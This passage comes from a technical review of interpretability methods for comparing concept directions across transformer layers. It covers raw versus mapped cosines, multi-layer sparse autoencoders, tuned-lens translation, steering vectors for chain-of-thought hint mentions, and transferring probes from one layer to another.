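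*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* makes a comparable check across training checkpoints. It compares a map that follows the training run with one that matches the run's endpoints in a single step, and tests both on sentiment steering vectors. Between layers, ridge penalties complicate the comparison because each map in the chain shrinks its prediction. Five maps that each shrink it by 5 percent leave 77 percent of the length, and if the shrinkage differs between directions, the angle changes too.

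Agreement between the long map and the chain doesn't rule out linear recombination. If one block copies formality into a new, orthogonal direction and a later block erases the original, both the long map and the chain predict the new direction perfectly, even though the direct cosine between the formality directions at the first and last layers is 0.

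## When does the choice of comparison change the verdict?

The choice matters most when the layers in between change a concept's direction in a way that a linear map can predict. The raw cosine is then low, which suggests that the direction drifted, while the mapped cosine is high, which suggests that it persisted. Nobody knows how often this happens, because very few studies seem to compute both cosines for the same concept directions. The closest large test compared features across layers with and without a learned map and reached the same main conclusion both ways.

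### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from every layer of a model. They treated each layer's activation as a separate training example, so the same dictionary of features had to describe all the layers. In the main experiments, the autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features for each activation, and the dictionary had 64 times as many features as each activation has coordinates. Most of the models were Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

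If a feature keeps its direction while the skip path carries it forward, the same entry in the autoencoder's dictionary should switch on at one layer and stay active at later ones, as Lawson and colleagues expected. If the direction changes with depth, the autoencoder needs different entries for different layers. They found that most features were active at several layers when they pooled 10 million tokens, but on any one token a feature was usually active at a single layer, which varied from token to token.

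They then stopped assuming that the layers share a basis. Using the tuned-lens translators that Belrose and colleagues had trained, they translated each activation before it entered the autoencoder and applied the inverse translation to the reconstruction. They expected features to be active at more layers after translation, because the translators should bring every layer closer to the final layer's coordinates.

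### Two ways to measure how far a feature spreads

To test this, Lawson and colleagues treat a feature's activity on one token as a probability distribution over layers. If a feature has activation 3 at layer 5 and activation 1 at layer 6, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The variance of the layer number $L$ then measures how widely the activity spreads. With $J$ for the feature and $T$ for the token, they report two ratios:

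$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{single-token} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The pooled ratio compares the spread of a typical feature over all its tokens with the spread of all features together. The single-token ratio compares a feature's spread on one token with its spread over all tokens. Here is what they give for some simple patterns in a model with 12 layers, if the activity of all features together is even across the layers:

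| When the feature is active | Pooled ratio | Single-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 on half of its tokens, layer 9 on the other half | 0.76 | 0 |
| Layers 3 to 9, equally, on every token | 0.34 | 1 |
| All 12 layers, equally, on every token | 1 | 1 |

The feature in the first row never persists, yet it has a higher pooled ratio than the feature in the second row, which persists through seven layers. A high pooled ratio therefore isn't evidence that features persist.

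On raw activations, the pooled ratio was between 54 and 88 percent and the single-token ratio was roughly 1 to 10 percent. After translation, the pooled ratio fell to between 37 and 41 percent, while the single-token ratio rose. The two pooled ranges aren't directly comparable, because the higher one covers different models with the same relative dictionary size and the lower one covers different dictionary sizes. But Lawson and colleagues also compare results with and without translation on the same models, and the pooled ratio falls there too.

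They had expected the opposite for the pooled ratio. However, the table shows that a lower pooled ratio and a higher single-token ratio are what one would see if features moved from the first pattern towards the second, which would mean that they persisted for longer. The single-token ratio also has the pooled variance as its denominator, so it rises automatically when that variance falls. If the pooled ratio drops from 70 to 40 percent and the total spread stays the same, the single-token ratio goes up by a factor of 1.75 even if no feature stays active any longer on any token. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the shared term:

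$$\text{pooled} \times \text{single-token} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\text{Var}(L)}$$

This product is the better measure of persistence on a token, and comparing it with and without translation would show whether persistence really increased.

Lawson and colleagues still call the findings "qualitatively similar" after translation. Their main finding was that features spread over many layers across a large sample but are confined to few layers on a single token. Translation made this contrast smaller but didn't remove it. In plots of the activity, they saw only a modest increase in how many layers a feature covered. Another of their measures of spread, the number of layers at which a feature is active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, fell after translation.

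### Why translation changed so little

Features may switch off mainly for reasons other than a changing basis. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features per activation, so a feature that is still in the residual stream drops out once 32 others are stronger. Lawson and colleagues also rescale the activations before encoding them, and activations grow with depth. If a block writes a feature at layer 5 and no later block changes it, its share of the activation still shrinks as later blocks add more. The feature can therefore become inactive without changing direction, and a change of coordinates would not prevent that.

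The translators may also be the wrong tool, because their training can leave many features where they were.

In a side experiment that tests translation more directly, Lawson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on single layers and tested each one on the other layers. Each did best on its own layer. In Pythia-70m, translating the activations made the autoencoders work worse on other layers. If the layers differed mainly by a change of basis that the tuned lens undoes, translation should have helped.

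The reconstruction results were mixed:

| Model | Variance unexplained, raw | Variance unexplained, translated | Added loss, raw | Added loss, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when reconstructions replace its activations. Translation roughly halved it in the smallest model and doubled it in the largest. The negative value would mean that Pythia-160m predicted text better from the reconstructions than from its own activations, which is hard to explain. The columns also measure error at different points, because Lawson and colleagues compute the unexplained variance on translated vectors but the loss after undoing the translation, and undoing it can enlarge errors in directions the translator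 had shrunk.

They also checked whether the dictionary contained several versions of the same feature for different layers by looking for pairs with similar decoder vectors. They found few compared with a dictionary of deliberately noisy copies. This rules out there being many near-duplicates, but the check would miss a concept whose direction had really changed. Two versions 73 degrees apart, the average Henry found between the start and end of a region, have a cosine of only about 0.29.

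None of these experiments compares the same directions with and without a map. Lawson and colleagues trained a new dictionary after translation, so its features may not correspond to the earlier ones.

### Steering vectors from different layers

Researchers sometimes want to know whether vectors for related concepts, taken from different layers, represent the same thing. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer and tried to steer the models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, question metadata containing an answer, grading code that reveals one, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

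For each hint, they computed a "contrastive" vector by subtracting the mean activation of responses that didn't mention the hint from the mean activation of responses that did. They took each vector from the layer where a probe best predicted whether the response would mention the hint, so the vectors came from very different depths. They compared the vectors directly, arguing that vectors from different depths "live in a shared space" because the residual stream is additive.

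They also built vectors at a single middle layer. These are the cosines for Gemma-3 12B, the largest of their three models:

| Pair of hints | Original layers | Contrastive vectors, original layers | Synthetic vectors, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and metadata | 15 and 12 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor and grading code | 15 and 7 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
| Professor and unauthorised access | 15 and 41 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
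| Metadata and grading code | 12 and 7 | −0.20 | 0.94 |
| Metadata and unauthorised access | 12 and 41 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Grading code and unauthorised access | 7 and 41 | −0.13 | 0.91 |

The grading-code vector looks unrelated to the others at the original layers, but all four hints seem to share nearly one direction at layer 24. The average cosine at the common layer was 0.88 in this model, 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B, although the vectors in the two smaller models were not consistently aligned at the original layers.

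The vectors in the last column differ from the others in both layer and method. Nguyen and colleagues built them from templated text that either mentions the hint or ignores it, rather than from the models' own responses. Either change could have raised the cosines, so the table can't show that depth had hidden the similarity.

Other results in the paper suggest that how the vectors are made matters a great deal. For the professor hint, Nguyen and colleagues compared contrastive and synthetic vectors at the same layer. The cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. In Gemma-3 4B, the contrastive vectors for the metadata and grading code hints came from layers 32 and 33 and had a cosine of 0.05, while the synthetic vectors for the same hints had a cosine of 0.95 at layer 17. The one-layer gap between the contrastive vectors is unlikely to explain that difference.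 Templates may also use similar wording for every hint, which would raise the cosine between the synthetic vectors.

Sampling noise probably contributes too. Some contrastive vectors were computed from only 41 responses that mention the hint, while the synthetic ones use about 260 to 290 texts of each kind. The missing comparison is to recompute the contrastive vectors at the common layer from the same responses. If their cosines also rose, depth would be the better explanation.

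Distance between layers doesn't explain the original cosines either. The professor and unauthorised-access vectors are 26 layers apart and have a cosine of 0.82, whereas most of the risk-taking vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues studied were close to the random level after eight layers. This may be because Nguyen and colleagues average over all the tokens of a response, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for the one vector that stayed similar across 14 to 16 layers.

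A few coordinates with very high variance could also be responsible. In Gemma-3 4B, the vector for grading code, from layer 33, and the vector for unauthorised access, from layer 15, have a cosine of −0.84, which Nguyen and colleagues don't interpret. If one coordinate dominated both vectors but had opposite signs in them, it would produce such a value.

### Re-estimating both vectors at one layer

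Re-estimation is a third option besides direct comparison and a learned map. The researcher uses the original examples to recompute both vectors at the same layer, then takes their cosine. Because the comparison is within one layer, it needs neither a map nor a basis shared across layers.

However, it tests whether two hints, or two concepts, have similar directions at that layer, not whether the professor vector at layer 15 persists to layer 41. Re-estimating that vector at layer 24 for both sides of the comparison would give the same vector twice, so the cosine would be exactly 1.

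The answer can also depend on the layer. Two concepts may share a direction in the middle layers and have different directions later, so a cosine similarity at layer 24 is weak evidence about layer 41. Nguyen and colleagues also plot the similarity of the synthetic vectors against depth, which guards against relying on an unusual layer.

Two vectors at the same layer can have similar effects even when their cosine is low. Nguyen and colleagues also found steering vectors by optimisation, which changed behavior by similar amounts to the contrastive and synthetic vectors at the same layer but were nearly perpendicular to them, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. The same can happen across layers. In Gemma-3 12B, one of their vectors from layer 3 had a cosine of only 0.04 with a layer 10 vector built on a different set of questions, but the layer 3 vector still made the model mention hints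 more often on those questions.

### Swapping the lens in a comparison of models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and found little change. The paper studies when researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one. One of its measures compares how two models' answers to true-or-false questions change when a sentence is deleted from the prompt. The squared correlation $r^2$ is high if deleting the same sentences changes both models' answers in the same way.

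To see at what depth this agreement appears, they applied the logit lens to five open models. At layer $l$ the score for "true" over "false" is

$$\ell_l = \text{RMSNorm}(h_l)\cdot v$$

where $v$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two words. Agreement stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55 percent of the depth, rose sharply over the next 15 percent, and ended near 0.40. A random direction in place of $v$ reached about 0.11 at the end, so roughly a quarter of the final agreement had nothing to do with the answer.

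Chlenski and colleagues then trained a tuned lens for each model and repeated the analysis on 100 held-out prompts, with 569 deleted segments. The choice of lens did not seem to matter much. They call this check exploratory because they used one random seed, tested few depths, and gave the models different amounts of lens training.

The result is only indirect evidence about concept directions. Apart from normalisation and an offset, the tuned lens replaces the read direction $v$ with $A_l^\top v$. Chlenski and colleagues compare the scores of different models, not these two directions, and scores can agree even when directions differ. For example, if two entries of an activation are always equal, the perpendicular read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores. So the cosine between concept directions at different layers might depend on the choice of lens, even though their conclusion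 about where models begin to agree appears robust to it.

### Studies that make both comparisons

*Steering Awareness* is the clearest case in which a map changes the verdict. Its direct cosine is 0.44 and its mapped cosine is 0.85, so the two comparisons would lead to opposite conclusions with a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.8. However, the later-layer vectors are the effects of injected vectors, not directions estimated separately from examples of the concept.

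Vompa and Tammet also found that fitting rotations made a large difference in their small logic model, but they were comparing activations with known input vectors rather than comparing concept directions from two layers.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies task vectors, which make a model perform a task. It replaces all the layers from a given depth to the end with one fitted linear map. With few exceptions, the mapped task vectors work almost as well as the originals. The paper also extracts the rotation from the fitted map, applies it to each task vector, and measures the cosine between the original and rotated vectors. This cosine rises steadily with depth.

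A direct comparison with the final layer would therefore probably make early task vectors look unstable, even though a linear map predicts their effects well. However, the cosine in the paper measures how far the rotation turns a vector, not how close the rotated vector is to a separately estimated later one. In the two-coordinate example from the discussion of fitted maps, the best rotation also turned a vector that the layers had left unchanged.

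*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) has the right kind of design, but it compares contexts at a single layer instead of comparing layers. It defines a cosine between the directions for the same digits in two contexts, before and after a Procrustes rotation. The rotation is fitted to align those same digit directions as closely as possible, so a high cosine after rotation is partly guaranteed.

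This is too little evidence to estimate how often a map changes the verdict. A good test would take fairly little work, because Henry already has directions for 493 combinations of model and concept. Someone could fit maps between the same layers on ordinary text and report both cosines for every combination.

### Four possible outcomes

The raw and mapped cosines can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to a baseline, which is the agreement between two halves of the data for the raw cosine and the result for shuffled or unrelated directions for the mapped one. The table applies when the map was fitted without the concept's own examples.

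| Raw cosine | Mapped cosine | Likely explanations | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The direction stayed in place; or both vectors share sampling noise or a dominant coordinate | Use different sentences at each layer, and repeat without the largest coordinates |
| High | Low | The map distorts a direction that stayed in place; or the vectors agree only in a part that the map suppresses | Compare $A\Delta_l - \Delta_l$ with the real change $\Delta_m - \Delta_l$, then steer with the part the map suppresses |
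| Low | High | The old direction remains beside a predictable addition; or later layers moved the concept to a new direction; or the map sends most vectors to the same place | Apply the earlier probe unchanged, calculate how much of the old difference remains, and map random directions |
| Low | Low | Later layers computed the concept in a way the map can't predict; or at least one estimate is mostly noise | Check the split-half cosine at both layers, then try a map that includes other token positions or is non-linear |

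If the direct and mapped cosines are both high, the map may have barely changed the direction, as can happen with the tuned lens. In that case, the mapped cosine adds no independent evidence.

A high raw cosine with a low mapped one often means the map is bad, but it can also reflect a real difference between the directions. Suppose the directions at two layers are (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), and a lens to the final layer keeps the first entry of both and multiplies the second by 0.05. The raw cosine is 0.98. The mapped vectors are (0.1, 0.05) and (−0.1, 0.05), and their cosine is −0.6. The raw cosine is high because the directions share a large second entry, while the mapped cosine is negative because their first entries, which have more influence on the output, have opposite signs. Adding each direction to the activations at its layer would show which cosine better reflects the effects on behavior.

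A low raw cosine and a high mapped cosine can both be correct, but they don't establish whether the model still represents the concept along its old direction.

The concept may still be present at the later layer even if both cosines are low. A probe trained there may detect it perfectly, because attention may have brought it in from other tokens or a block may have computed it non-linearly.

### Testing an earlier probe at a later layer

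A researcher can test whether a direction still encodes the concept at a later layer by training a probe at the earlier layer and applying the same weights at the later one. This needs no learned map, but it assumes both layers use the same basis.

Let $w$ be the probe from the earlier layer and $\Delta_m$ the difference of means at the later layer. The gap between the two classes' average probe scores at the later layer is $w \cdot \Delta_m$. Suppose the formality difference at the earlier layer is (4, 0) and the probe is (1, 0). If later layers turn the difference into (4, 40), the raw cosine is about 0.1, but the gap is still 4. If they turn it into (0, 40), the raw cosine and the gap are both 0. A full matrix could predict either outcome from the earlier layer, so a high mapped cosine wouldn't distinguish them, but the gap in the earlier probe's scores does.

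*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies the same idea between models. It applies a base model's probe, unchanged, at the same layer of a model derived from that base, and measures the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions for unsafe and safe prompts. The probes can keep working even though this direction rotates. The paper explains that a probe's score depends only on the part of an activation along the probe, so movement perpendicular to the probe doesn't change the score.

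*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tests probes across layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Probes trained on earlier layers worked better at later layers than later probes did at earlier ones. The paper concludes that layers add new features while preserving old ones. Skip connections make this plausible, since a later probe may rely on something the model hasn't yet computed at the earlier layer. Language models may overwrite more of their activations, so the result may not fully apply to them.

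A probe can fail even when the gap between the two classes' mean scores is unchanged. Suppose the gap is 4 at both layers, but the standard deviation of the scores within each class grows from 1 to 8 because later layers add unrelated content along $w$. If the scores are normally distributed, the probability that a random formal sentence scores higher than a random informal one (the AUROC) falls from 0.998 to 0.64. The researcher should therefore report the gap and the spread separately. AUROC is a better summary than accuracy because a shift in the average activation can make the old threshold inaccurate without changing the ranking of the sentences.

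A success has two possible explanations as well. The skip path may have carried the difference forward, or one block may have removed it and another written it back. The residual update makes it possible to check. If $\Delta F_k$ is the difference between what layer $k$ adds, on average, to formal and to informal sentences, then

$$w \cdot \Delta_m = w \cdot \Delta_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} w \cdot \Delta F_k$$

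If every term in the sum is close to zero, the skip path carried the original gap forward. If one layer contributes −4 and a later one +4, the final gap is the same, but the model erased the original gap and then rebuilt it.
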